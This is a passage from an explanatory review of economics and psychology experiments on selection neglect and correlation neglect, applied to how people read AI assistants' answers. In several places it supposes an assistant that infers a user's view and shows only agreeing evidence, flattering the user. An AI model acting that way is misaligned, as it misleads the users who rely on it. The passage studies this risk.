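Laziness does not explain much of the neglect. People with better school grades neglected less, and so did people who took longer, but the effect of time was small. If the correlation were causal, moving someone from complete neglect to the correct answer would take about four extra minutes per task, and the average task took 48 seconds. Participants normally worked on two tasks at once, which might have overloaded them, so Enke had another 75 people do the tasks one at a time. Their average χ was still 0.42.

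### Why the missing numbers drop out

Enke considers two explanations. People may not think of the missing numbers, and so average only the numbers they see. Or they may think of the missing numbers but be unable to work out their values or how to include them. Both explanations predict an estimate that is too high in the second task, but they suggest different remedies. A reminder should help people who forget the missing numbers, while people who can't make the correction need to be taught how or given the answer.

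As one check, participants answered two questions that tested the relevant reasoning directly. They had to estimate the average of ten numbered balls drawn by a computer, supposing in one question that all the numbers were above 100 and in the other that all were below 100. Almost 80 per cent gave the correct answers, 130 and 70. Most participants could therefore work out the expected value of a missing number when prompted.

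#### Removing the selection

The median of 120 in the second task is awkward to interpret because it is what someone would answer if they remembered the two missing numbers but assumed each was 100, the average of all the numbers the computer could draw. Such a person would have noticed that numbers were missing, and their only mistake would be not realizing that, under the rule, those numbers had to be low.

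To test for this, Enke gave 75 people a version with no selection, called Random. They saw the first of eight numbers and three others chosen at random, then had to estimate the average of all eight. Counting each of the four hidden numbers as 100 was now correct. One task again showed 150, 110, 150 and 110, so the correct estimate was (520 + 400) / 8, or 115. The median answer was 120, between the correct estimate and the 130 that comes from ignoring the hidden numbers. Across all the tasks, neglect did not differ significantly from neglect under the selection rule. Enke concludes that most of the neglectful participants left the hidden numbers out altogether rather than misjudging them.

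This result also limits what we can conclude about tailoring from the main experiment. People apparently ignored hidden numbers to much the same degree whether or not the program had picked the visible ones to suit their guess. Tailoring mattered because leaving out the numbers that disagree with a participant's guess pushes the estimate towards that guess, whereas leaving out a random set pushes some estimates up and others down.

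The Random result may also reflect base-rate neglect. Participants knew in advance that the numbers average 100, and those who ignored the hidden numbers ignored this too. People can make this mistake without misunderstanding a source. In an earlier version of the experiment, the target was the average of 15 numbers, nine of which nobody saw in any form, and even the control group mostly ignored those nine. Some of the error in the main experiment may therefore come from a general habit of relying on the sample, which would also affect people dealing with an honest source.

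#### Making the visible numbers harder to average

Enke also varied how hard the visible numbers were to process while keeping the missing ones easy. Half the balls in the urn were now 70s and the other half were above 100. After a guess of "above", a participant only had to remember that every missing number was a 70. In the Simple version all the high balls were 130s, so the screen might show 130 four times. In the Complex version it might instead show 150, 104, 148 and 114. The Few version kept the Complex numbers but based the average on only two draws, so a participant might see a single 150 and have to remember one missing 70.

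Average χ was 0.13 in Simple and 0.22 in Few, and the median was zero in both. In Complex, χ was higher by about 0.2 to 0.3, although people spent longer on it. Enke attributes this to the arithmetic, which keeps people busy and makes them less likely to think about what is missing.

The comparison does not completely rule out the other explanation, because someone in Complex who remembered the 70s could still have settled for the easier average of the four visible numbers. Including two 70s is no harder in Complex than in Simple, but the full calculation is harder, since it means adding six numbers, four of them awkward, and dividing by six. A reminder is a cleaner test because it leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

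#### A one-line hint

For 72 participants, Enke added one sentence to the instructions and the decision screen, telling them to also pay attention to the balls that the program did not show. Another 75 people in the same sessions did the original task without this hint. The median and mean χ were both 0.50 without the hint; with it, the median was 0.10 and the mean was 0.30.

The hint gave no clue to the missing numbers' values and no method for including them, so the people it helped must already have been able to make the correction. This is good evidence for Enke's view that the missing numbers had not come to mind, although a participant who had noticed them and thought them unimportant might also have taken the hint as a sign that they mattered. The gap between the median and the mean suggests that the hint brought many people close to the correct answer but left others far from it.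 Enke accepts that some participants probably struggled with the logic of selection.

These participants knew the rule, and most could do the necessary reasoning when asked, yet on average they made only about half of the correction. So a person can understand that a source selects what it shows and still forget this soon afterwards, when looking at what it provided.

#### Feedback and disagreement

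Another 75 people first did six extra tasks, and after each pair they learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. In the usual eight tasks that followed, they still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. This is less surprising given that the feedback never included the missing numbers, so people could see that they were wrong but not why. Even someone who reasoned correctly in the second task would have been off by about 3 points on average, because the missing numbers could be anything from 50 to 90.

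Seeing other people's estimates didn't help much either. In the 2017 version of the study, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had received exactly the same information, then let them revise their own. Most kept their original estimates, whether or not they had neglected the missing numbers. Those who had neglected them were fairly confident in their approach. However, they saw only the others' estimates, and it might have helped more if someone had told them they had forgotten the low numbers.

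### Whether the result has held up

The core finding has held across Enke's own experiments. In the earlier version with 15 numbers, participants also showed neglect on average, split into correct and neglectful types, did better with a hint and showed more neglect in more complex tasks. The group that repeated the main task alongside the hint had an average χ of 0.50, almost the same as the original group's.

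Other teams have since studied selection neglect with different tasks, including López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, 2022) and Barron, Huck and Jehiel (*Everyday Econometricians*, 2024). Barron et al. found strong evidence of it in an investment game.

Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, studied a program that adapts to what people do instead of what they guess. Participants learned to sort imaginary aliens into groups. The program tracked how likely each learner was to look at each feature of the aliens, and used this to personalise what they saw. According to PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, these learners saw a narrower range of aliens than a control group and made more errors when sorting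 new ones. Unlike Enke's participants, they had not stated an opinion for the program to use. An assistant that infers a user's views from earlier conversations works in a similar way, and the user may find it even harder to remember that it selects information based on something they never knowingly said.

### From numbers on a screen to an AI assistant

Like the assistant in the egg example, Enke's program learns a person's view, shows only true information, and favours whatever agrees with that view. These are the similarities that matter most for the theory. Forgetting the missing evidence also doesn't seem to depend on the evidence being numerical. But the experiment differs from ordinary use of an assistant in several ways, most of which suggest that neglect would be worse outside the laboratory.

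#### A neutral machine

The program had nothing to gain from what participants believed. A source with an obvious motive may get more scrutiny, because the motive reminds people of what the source might be leaving out. People who hear a car dealer praise an engine may well wonder about the brakes. AI users who think of their assistant as a product designed to please them should therefore neglect missing information less than the participants in Bonn did.

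Users who think of an AI assistant as a reference book get no such reminder, and its even tone probably encourages that view. Enke's participants had just read a precise description of the rule, and many still forgot to apply it, so users who only vaguely suspect that chatbots are agreeable seem unlikely to do better.

#### Abstract numbers

Participants had little attachment to their first guess, because it followed a random draw and the instructions encouraged them to go along with it. Attachment to an opinion should make people more likely to neglect missing evidence. Someone who has worried about eggs for years, for example, has more reason to welcome support for that view and less reason to look for what was left out. Reading three studies also takes more effort than averaging four numbers. If mental effort crowds out thoughts of missing evidence, as the Complex version suggests, people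 should neglect it even more when they read real evidence.

People should neglect missing information less on familiar topics. Someone who has often read that eggs are harmless may remember this when the assistant leaves it out, whereas nothing in the laboratory task would remind participants of a missing 70. But this would mainly help people who already know the subject, and they have less need of an assistant's answer.

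Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested whether a realistic setting changes how people handle the same statistics. Some participants had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and others which of two urns a series of balls came from. Everyone knew the probabilities. Some signals were equally likely whichever suspect or urn was the right answer, so they should not have changed anyone's beliefs. Participants still revised their beliefs after 76 per cent of these signals in the theft task, by an average of 14 percentage points, and after 64 per cent in the urn task, by an average of 10 points.

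This experiment involved no selection, so it bears on neglect only indirectly. It is evidence against the idea that people reason more carefully when the numbers are turned into a story. Unexpectedly, people often went back to exactly 50 per cent, so an irrelevant detail could weaken a user's opinion instead of strengthening it. People evidently cope better with an absence of information when it is marked on the screen. When the researchers kept the story but replaced the empty clues with a plain message that there was no new information, the average revision fell to 5 points and the returns to 50 per cent almost disappeared.

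#### A known rule

Unlike Enke's participants, AI users don't know the selection rule. This should make neglect more common, because people can't recall a rule they were never told. It also makes the error harder to define, because a user who doesn't know whether the assistant selects should correct less than one who knows that it does. In the earlier example, the right answer was 68 per cent under uncertainty and 62 per cent with a known rule. Some of what looks like neglect in a real conversation could therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing.

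A brief label can make people think about filtering. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a general summary or as filtered to suit their preferences. People were less confident in their decisions when they thought the reviews were filtered, apparently because they were sceptical. This is evidence that they were suspicious, but it doesn't show that they corrected their beliefs.

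#### A known number of missing items

Participants knew that there were six numbers and could tell by counting that the screen showed only four. When an assistant gives a user three studies, nothing shows that any are missing, and the user doesn't know whether it left out two others or two hundred. *Mislearning from Censored Data* argues that people are most likely to neglect selection when the data contain no reminder of it. The laboratory screen gave participants a fairly good reminder. The lack of one is probably the main reason neglect would be worse with an assistant.

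The same degree of neglect, χ, also produces a much larger mistake when more evidence is missing. The rule in Bonn never hid more than two of the six numbers, and it had to show some contrary numbers when there weren't enough agreeable ones. In the earlier example with thirty studies about eggs, the assistant could hide twenty-seven, and a user who completely neglected the missing studies would arrive at 93 per cent instead of about 50.

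Unlike Enke's participants, AI users can ask for the evidence on the other side. This could remove most of the problem, but only for users who think to ask, and the experiment suggests that many people won't think about the missing evidence unless they are prompted to.

The registered trial *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* is designed to study several of these differences together. Participants make a prediction and then consult an AI that either remembers the prediction or does not. The trial will test whether memory shifts the AI's answer towards the participant's view, and compare how much weight people give the answer in each case. It will also explore whether people treat the answer from an AI that remembers their prediction as if it were unrelated to what they had told it.

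## Selected evidence in other experiments and in markets

Enke's program chose numbers to suit each person's guess, but people also overlook missing evidence when the selection is unrelated to their views. Researchers have tested this with legal arguments, coloured balls, vague messages from interested parties and records of past investments. In one of these experiments, people corrected almost completely for the missing evidence, which gives some idea of what they need to do so.

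### Hearing one side of a dispute

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after its manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor. The representative argued that the store had allowed such visits for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract let it send him to a back room.

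All the students read the background to each case. Some then read both sides' arguments, while others read only one side's. They all estimated how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Those who read one side knew that the jurors had read both, and the researchers reminded them of this with every case.

Students who read both sides estimated 11.3 jurors on average. Those who read only the plaintiff's side estimated 12.3, and those who read only the defendant's side estimated 9.5. An argument that is better than a reader expected would justify some movement towards it, but arguments should be worse than expected about as often. In all six cases, the estimates leaned towards the side the students had read. The arguments also added no facts to the background, so a reader could have predicted most of the other side's argument.

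The lean toward the side people heard was larger when the arguments were longer and delivered by a person. Another 203 students watched actors give closing speeches of nearly four minutes in two of the cases. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer estimated that 12.6 jurors would side with the plaintiff, while those who heard only the defendant's lawyer estimated 7.7. The gap was almost five jurors, compared with about three and a half when the same two cases were presented in writing.

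Hearing one side also made people more confident. The students gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number of jurors. The range averaged 10.4 jurors for those who read one side and 11.1 for those who read both, although it should be wider for someone who has to guess at half of the arguments. Students who read one side were no more accurate than those who read both, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that people base their confidence on how consistent the information is, and one advocate's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones. When the researchers later asked people directly, 60 per cent said that hearing both sides would make them more confident and only 25 per cent said less confident, so most people had the right principle but didn't apply it.

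In the last experiment, a single question removed more than half of the bias. 149 Stanford students read one side of each of two cases, and half of them first rated whether the arguments they hadn't seen would be weaker or stronger. The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's readers was 7.1 jurors without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the missing side only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so the bias evidently came less from a low opinion of the other side's case than from not thinking about it. This fits the effect of Enke's one-line hint, although legal arguments have no exact benchmark, so we can't tell whether the remaining gap of 2.7 was too large.

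The bias was largest in cases where both sides had strong arguments and small in cases where nearly all the jurors agreed. One-sided evidence therefore did the most harm on the questions where hearing both sides would have been most useful.

### A rule people can use

López-Pérez and colleagues found conditions in which the bias vanished. Their participants were students at the University of Valencia. Each had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball but only one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many red balls the urn contained, and could win €10 for being right in a round chosen at random.

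This rule badly distorts the sample that participants see. About 87 per cent of the visible balls will be red if the urn has 40 red balls, and slightly more than half will be red even if it has only 10. Someone who treats the visible balls as representative of the urn will therefore tend to guess 60 whatever the urn contains.

Three groups of 62 people did this task with different instructions. One knew the exact rule. Another knew that they would see only some of the five draws, but not how the computer chose them. The third didn't know that anything was missing. A person who corrected properly would guess 60 about a third of the time.

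| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Participants who won the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Neither | 56.6% | 38.7% |

Knowing the rule eliminated the inflation, but knowing only that some draws were hidden made no significant difference to the guesses. It didn't make people more cautious either, since average confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose over the rounds.

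The rise in confidence is odd, because the evidence of selection was growing. Over ten rounds, someone with 40 red balls in the urn would typically see about 20 red balls and 3 blue. Participants knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red, and a random sample from even that urn would be so lopsided only about once in 200 times. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the rule find it too hard to reason about all the possible rules, so they assume there is none. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because in the two groups that weren't told the rule, the participants who did best on a test of reflective thinking most consistently took the balls at face value. Having studied statistics didn't protect people from inflated guesses.

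Participants who knew the rule did better than Enke's participants, who also knew the rule in their experiment. The most likely reason is that the correction was easy. Any ball that the computer didn't show had to be blue, so a participant who saw two red balls could count "two out of five" without estimating anything. The measure was also less sensitive, because with only three possible answers a small amount of neglect might not change a guess. Even in this group, only 57 per cent of guesses matched what the rules of probability recommend, but the errors didn't favour red.

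An AI user is closest to the middle group. They may have heard that chatbots are agreeable and so know that something is probably missing, but they can't work out from that how many studies are on the other side.

### Reading silence as bad news

Unlike a computer that hides blue balls, a seller usually has a reason to hide things. Economic theory predicts that this makes buyers better at accounting for the selection.

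Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can prove the number or keep quiet, but can't lie, and earns more when the buyer guesses higher.

1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would guess 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it.
2. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers lower their guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 now prove theirs.
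3. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and buyers guess 1.5. Sellers with a 2 prove theirs as well.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers treat silence as a 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*, an idea that goes back to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. It implies that a sceptical reader can recover everything a self-interested source tries to hide. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a school describes a student as "in the top ten", the reader can infer that the student came tenth, because the school would have said "in the top nine" if it could.

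The argument works only if readers assume the worst about what is withheld. If half of all buyers ignore the seller's motive and guess 3 whenever a seller keeps quiet, sellers whose number is 1 or 2 can gain by hiding it. The other buyers correctly take silence to mean 1.5 on average, so the average guess across all buyers is 2.25, which is more than either seller would get by proving the number. The credulous buyers overestimate by 1.5 on average. The sceptical buyers are right on average, but they lose information because of the others' credulity, since they can no longer tell a 1 from a 2.

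Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game of this type in the laboratory. The senders, who held the information, disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

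The same asymmetry appears when the source selects data instead of keeping quiet. In an experiment described in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, one participant played a researcher who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and another decided whether to approve the result. The paper reports that the researchers behaved much as theory predicts, while the evaluators departed from it significantly. It also reports that the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

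Unravelling also assumes that readers know the direction of the source's bias, and that the source has the missing information and could freely reveal it. A user who knows that an assistant tends to agree with them could reason as the buyers do, that it would have given them a third study if it had one. But the assistant's slant differs from user to user, so each user has to work out its direction from what they themselves said.

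### When doubt is unwelcome

A reader may be able to make the sceptical inference but prefer not to. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* by changing what the hidden number meant to the reader.

A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a range that had to include it, such as "1, 2 or 3". The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess. In some pairs, the number was the receiver's rank on an IQ test in a group of five, where 1 was the best. In others, it was a rank with no meaning. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed low and others when the receiver guessed high, and receivers knew which kind of sender they had. Each receiver played ten rounds without feedback, and the analysis covers 2,000 rounds, about 500 in each of the four conditions.

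If a sender who profits from low guesses sends "1, 2 or 3", the sceptical guess is 3, because a sender who had seen a 1 or a 2 would have sent something narrower. When the number is an IQ rank, making that guess means turning down a compliment. (The senders didn't know what the numbers meant, so they weren't trying to flatter anyone.)

Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, where 0 is the end of the range that the sender would like, 0.5 is the middle, and 1 is the fully sceptical end. With senders who wanted low guesses, receivers averaged 0.58 when the number meant nothing and 0.47 when it was their IQ rank. With senders who wanted high guesses, being sceptical about one's rank meant believing it was good. Receivers averaged 0.64 when the number meant nothing, and not significantly more when it was their rank. People were less sceptical when scepticism led to a conclusion they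 disliked, but not more sceptical when it led to one they liked. Scepticism fell most when the sceptical guess was a particularly bad rank.

Wishful thinking may not be the whole explanation. Receivers who believed they had done well on the test were less sceptical when scepticism meant accepting a bad rank and more sceptical when it meant accepting a good one, and some of them had good reason for that belief. In theory, receivers should follow the message whatever they believe about their performance, but only if senders always choose the range that theory predicts. Senders did so about 70 per cent of the time, so a receiver could rely on their own impression of the test without wishful thinking.

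With meaningless numbers, receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted and still guessed only slightly to the sceptical side of the middle. Those who solved more of the IQ puzzles were more sceptical, so part of the difficulty is working through the steps of the argument.

A chatbot that praises a user's business plan puts the user in much the same position as the receivers of flattering ranks. But an answer that confirms a user's view isn't always good news. A user who fears that eggs cause cancer and receives three alarming studies would probably rather have been wrong. Motivated scepticism might even help that user doubt the answer, although Hagenbach and Saucet's results suggest that it wouldn't help much.

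### Learning from the projects that went ahead

Sometimes nobody selects the evidence on purpose. People considering a restaurant, a degree or a child see how it turned out for those who tried it, but not how it would have turned out for everyone else.

In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave people 100 rounds to learn about such a situation. In each round, a participant recommended either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project was worth 5 points if it was good and 1 if it was bad, while the safe one had a known payoff that varied from round to round. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only if the majority chose it.

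In one version, the computers' recommendations contained no information, so the record of risky projects was a fair sample. In the other, the computers tended to recommend good projects, so the projects that went ahead looked better than risky projects in general. Some of them would have gone ahead whatever the participant recommended, because both computers were in favour. A participant's recommendation made a difference only when the computers disagreed, which is when the project was more doubtful. To choose well, participants only had to count how often the project was good in past rounds where they had cast the deciding vote, and the screen showed everything they needed to do this.

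Only a couple of participants appeared to understand the problem. Among those whose behaviour became stable, Esponda and Vespa found that the average person recommended the risky project when the safe one paid less than 1.90 points in the version without selection, and less than 2.29 in the version with it. For someone indifferent to risk, these cut-offs imply a belief that about 22 and 32 per cent of risky projects are good.

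However, people did better than they would have if they had ignored selection completely. The median participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which they had cast the deciding vote, apparently because those rounds felt more like their own doing. This helped only partly, since such rounds made up just a third of the total, but it shows that a person can correct somewhat for selection without realising there is any.

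Barron and colleagues had participants learn from other investors in a game where the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to 22 or more. Each investor sees one die before deciding whether to invest. They also see the value of the same die and the outcome for earlier projects, but only those in which somebody invested. The earlier investor may have seen a different die.

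Suppose an investor's die shows 7. The other two must add up to at least 15, which has a probability of 21 per cent. If earlier investors had looked at one of the other two dice and invested only when it showed 7 or more, the recorded projects where the first die was 7 would have a success rate of 45 per cent. An investor who trusted the record would think the project more than twice as likely to succeed as it is.

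The same arithmetic shows that better judgement by other people makes the record more misleading. If earlier investors had required a 9, the recorded success rate would be 55 per cent. If they had instead looked at the same die as the current investor, the record would show the true 21 per cent, because it would include every project with a 7. Barron and colleagues found both patterns. Naive participants became more overoptimistic when an unbiased computer player replaced one of three human players, and their overoptimism disappeared when investors' impressions of a project were highly correlated.

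Participants had a full description of how the game worked and could have calculated the odds without the record, but they still relied heavily on the record. In a further experiment, conducted online, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with known odds. Some lotteries used the investment's correct odds, and others used the odds that a naive reader of the record would infer. An overwhelming majority of participants behaved as if they were at least partly naive. Simplifying the selection process reduced this naivety, but a substantial amount remained.

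This error can look like arrogance or wishful thinking. Entrepreneurs are often too optimistic about their chances, and researchers usually attribute this to overconfidence. But Barron and colleagues point out that someone with a modest view of their abilities could make the same mistake by studying only businesses that somebody thought worth starting.

### Funds, wages and job applicants

Investment companies can exploit selection neglect by advertising their best funds. Suppose none of the managers has any skill, and every fund has an even chance of beating the market each year. A given fund has about a 3 per cent chance of beating the market five years in a row. If a company runs 30 independent funds, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and the company can truthfully advertise that fund's record.

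Koehler and Mercer studied advertisements of this sort in 2009 and, according to Barron and colleagues, found that both experts and novice investors failed to allow for the selection. López-Pérez and colleagues cite the same work for the point that readers, especially experts, are likely to realise that a company picked its best funds if they learn that it runs another 28 besides the two in the advertisement. That would explain how professionals can know that companies choose what to advertise and still be misled by an advertisement that doesn't mention the other funds.

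Barron and colleagues also describe two studies of the labour market that found selection neglect. One looked at how workers judge the pay penalty for working part-time when they know the average hourly wages of full-time and part-time employees. The two groups may differ in occupation or experience, so the gap between the averages isn't what a particular worker would lose by cutting their hours. The other looked at recruitment in a mostly male profession. Employers who rely on a stereotype about women in general, even an accurate one, may misjudge the women who apply, because women who choose that profession may differ from women in general.

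Sellers of consumer goods often don't disclose quality even where the theory of unravelling predicts that they would. One possible explanation is that buyers don't treat silence as bad news, but Hagenbach and Saucet note that disclosure may cost money and that sellers may not know the quality themselves. Sellers' silence is therefore weaker evidence of buyers' credulity than the laboratory results are.

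### Motive, experience and stakes

People seem to correct for filtered information better when they know a precise filtering rule than when they know only the motive behind it. In the urn experiment, people had no reason to suspect anyone, yet they corrected well once they knew that every missing ball was blue. The students reading legal arguments knew that they had heard from only one side, and the receivers of vague messages knew what the sender would earn, but both groups corrected too little. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. The pattern makes sense, though, because people can infer the direction of a slant from a motive but need a precise rule to infer its size.

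Practice has mixed effects, perhaps because the feedback differs in what it reveals. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game became more sceptical with repeated feedback, presumably because they found out what the silent senders had been hiding. Esponda and Vespa's participants had 100 rounds of experience but never learned how the rejected projects would have turned out, so each round gave them more of the same selected evidence. People who use an AI assistant every day are in a similar position to Esponda and Vespa's participants. They may discover that an answer was wrong, but they don't normally learn which studies the assistant left out, so there is little reason to expect heavy users to correct for the omissions better than new ones.

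The laboratory payments were too small to show how people reason when a mistake would be expensive. Evidence from savings and wages, where the stakes are much higher, suggests that neglect persists, though there is no exact benchmark to measure it against. High stakes give people a reason to look for more information, but López-Pérez and colleagues observe that someone with few doubts about a guess is unlikely to pay to find out how the sample was chosen. Their participants were as confident when they did not know the selection rule as when they did.

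## Counting the same evidence twice

Selection neglect requires some evidence to be missing. Correlation neglect can mislead even people who have seen all of it.

Suppose a user gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, then reads a study whose finding is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The assistant then explains the same finding in new words, without naming the study. If the user multiplies by three again, they reach 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and a third version would take them to 96 per cent. They should have stayed at 75 per cent, because an assistant that is only rewording the study would do so whether or not the claim is true, which makes the likelihood ratio for the rewording 1.

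The same thing happens when the AI repeats the user's own evidence. Someone who is 75 per cent confident in a view could become 90 per cent confident after the AI rephrases their reason for holding it.

Double counting exaggerates whatever the first piece of evidence suggested. A user whose first study pointed the other way would drop to 25 per cent, and then to 10 after hearing the same study reworded. The gap between the two users would grow from 50 points after one study each to 80 after each heard their study again.

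Ignoring the second answer isn't a safe rule either. If it combines the old study with a new and equally strong one, the user's confidence should rise to 90 per cent. Counting the old study again would raise it to 96 per cent, and ignoring the answer would leave it at 75. To update correctly, the user needs to know how much of the answer is new.

### One number in four reports

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2013, published in a journal in 2019), Enke and Zimmermann gave people a version of this problem with an exact solution. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. Participants saw A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries. Each intermediary had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer, and participants knew this.

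In one task the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and do the same for C and D. The best answer was the average of the four original estimates:

(12 + 9 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 7.75

Someone who takes the reports at face value averages those instead:

(12 + 10.5 + 11 + 6) / 4 = 9.875

This gives computer A 62.5 per cent of the weight, when it should have 25. Such answers are still right on average over many tasks, because A is as likely to be too high as too low. But each one moves too far in the direction of A's error, and the typical error is about a third larger.

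A control group got the same information with the four estimates kept separate. The table gives the median neglect parameter χ, from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete neglect):

| Version of the task | Reports share a source | Reports are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Three times the stakes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Different numbers, wording and payment rule | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Participants also trade in a market | 0.69 | 0.04 |
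| Simplified | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The market groups had 144 people each, and the other groups had 47 or 48. People in the control groups did almost perfectly, so averaging wasn't the obstacle. Tripling the stakes made no difference, so the obstacle also wasn't a lack of effort that more money could fix. Participants did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones.

As with selection neglect, a value in the middle of the range describes few people well. Enke and Zimmermann sorted the 94 people who faced a shared source at standard or high stakes into two types. About 17 per cent showed almost no neglect, and the other 83 per cent had an average χ of 0.79.

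The result from the simplified task is the most encouraging, although individual answers varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann explain it by arguing that people have to notice the double counting before they can use their mathematical skill to undo it, and that they are less likely to notice as the number of signals and messages grows. They also used a treatment called Multiply to test whether people simply accept any distorted number they see. Median neglect was zero, so the difficulty seems to lie specifically in spotting that several messages share a source. This is hard to spot in conversations with an assistant, because the messages are long, arrive over days or weeks, and come with no diagram showing which of them came from the same study.

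Enke and Zimmermann show mathematically that if several reports are based on the same wrong signal, the expected error of a person who overlooks this grows with the number of reports. Asking an assistant to explain its answer five different ways could therefore mislead such a person more than asking once.

The 2013 version of the study reports two more results that are relevant outside the laboratory. In the market, prices were too high when the shared signal was high and too low when it was low, so trading with other people did not correct the error. The traders who neglected correlation most earned least. In a separate test, participants read two newspaper articles about related forecasts from different research institutes, then forecast the growth of the German economy. They neglected correlation here too, when the information came from ordinary prose instead of computers and intermediaries.

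Psychologists have studied the everyday form of this error as the "illusion of consensus". Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported in 2019 that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when they relied on several independent ones, even if the participants had just said that independent sources were more believable. They knew the principle but didn't apply it, like the participants in Enke's study who understood the selection rule but still forgot the missing numbers.

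### When people give related evidence too little weight

Correlation neglect should always make people overvalue related signals. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that it doesn't. (They open with a professional example. The statistician Andrew Gelman admitted that updates to a forecast of the 2016 US election had ignored the correlation among early-voting tallies.)

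Their 172 participants, in Amsterdam and Toronto, predicted the earnings of fictitious companies from ten forecasts made by two groups of analysts. In the main comparison, group A's forecasts had independent errors. Group B's were individually more accurate, but part of the error was common to the whole group. The researchers varied the size of that common part and told participants exactly how the errors arose.

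A common error matters because averaging can't remove it. With five forecasts from each group, the formulas in the paper imply these weights for group B's average:

| Group B's errors | Correct weight | Weight if a person ignores correlation | Weight if they also misjudge noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 28% | 65% | about 55% |
| Mostly separate | 61% | 65% | about 55% |

People gave strongly related forecasts too much weight, as earlier research would suggest, but gave weakly related ones too little. Hossain and Okui explain both results by adding a second error, *overprecision*, the belief that information is more accurate than it is. Their estimates suggest that people ignored correlation almost completely and also treated variance, the usual measure of noise, as if it were roughly its own square root. This makes noisy and good forecasts seem more alike than they are, so people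 give group B too little credit for its better individual forecasts. The last column of the table shows the combined effect: the weight is the same in both rows, so it is too high in one and too low in the other.

A second part of the experiment comes closer to an assistant that repeats the user's view. After making a prediction, each participant saw the average prediction of everyone in the session, including their own, and could revise. Participants who thought the others were as well informed as they were should have adopted the average. Instead, they kept 19 to 26 per cent of the weight on their own prediction, so they counted it twice and underused other people's information. Hossain and Okui attribute this to overprecision as well, since people underestimate how much noise an average removes.

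### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

The same combination appears among professionals who use AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probability that each abnormality was present. The AI was an image classifier that had no information about the radiologist's opinion, so it could not have tailored its answer. Its only input was the same X-ray the radiologist saw, and the radiologists knew this.

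The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its reading and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

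To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to cases that the same radiologist had assessed both with and without the AI:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing it

An ideal reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading lacked. The researchers compared a version of the formula that counts the AI's evidence this way with one that treats the two readings as independent. The second version fitted best, and the tests clearly rejected the alternatives. Its estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight, and they mistakenly treated it as independent of their own reading.

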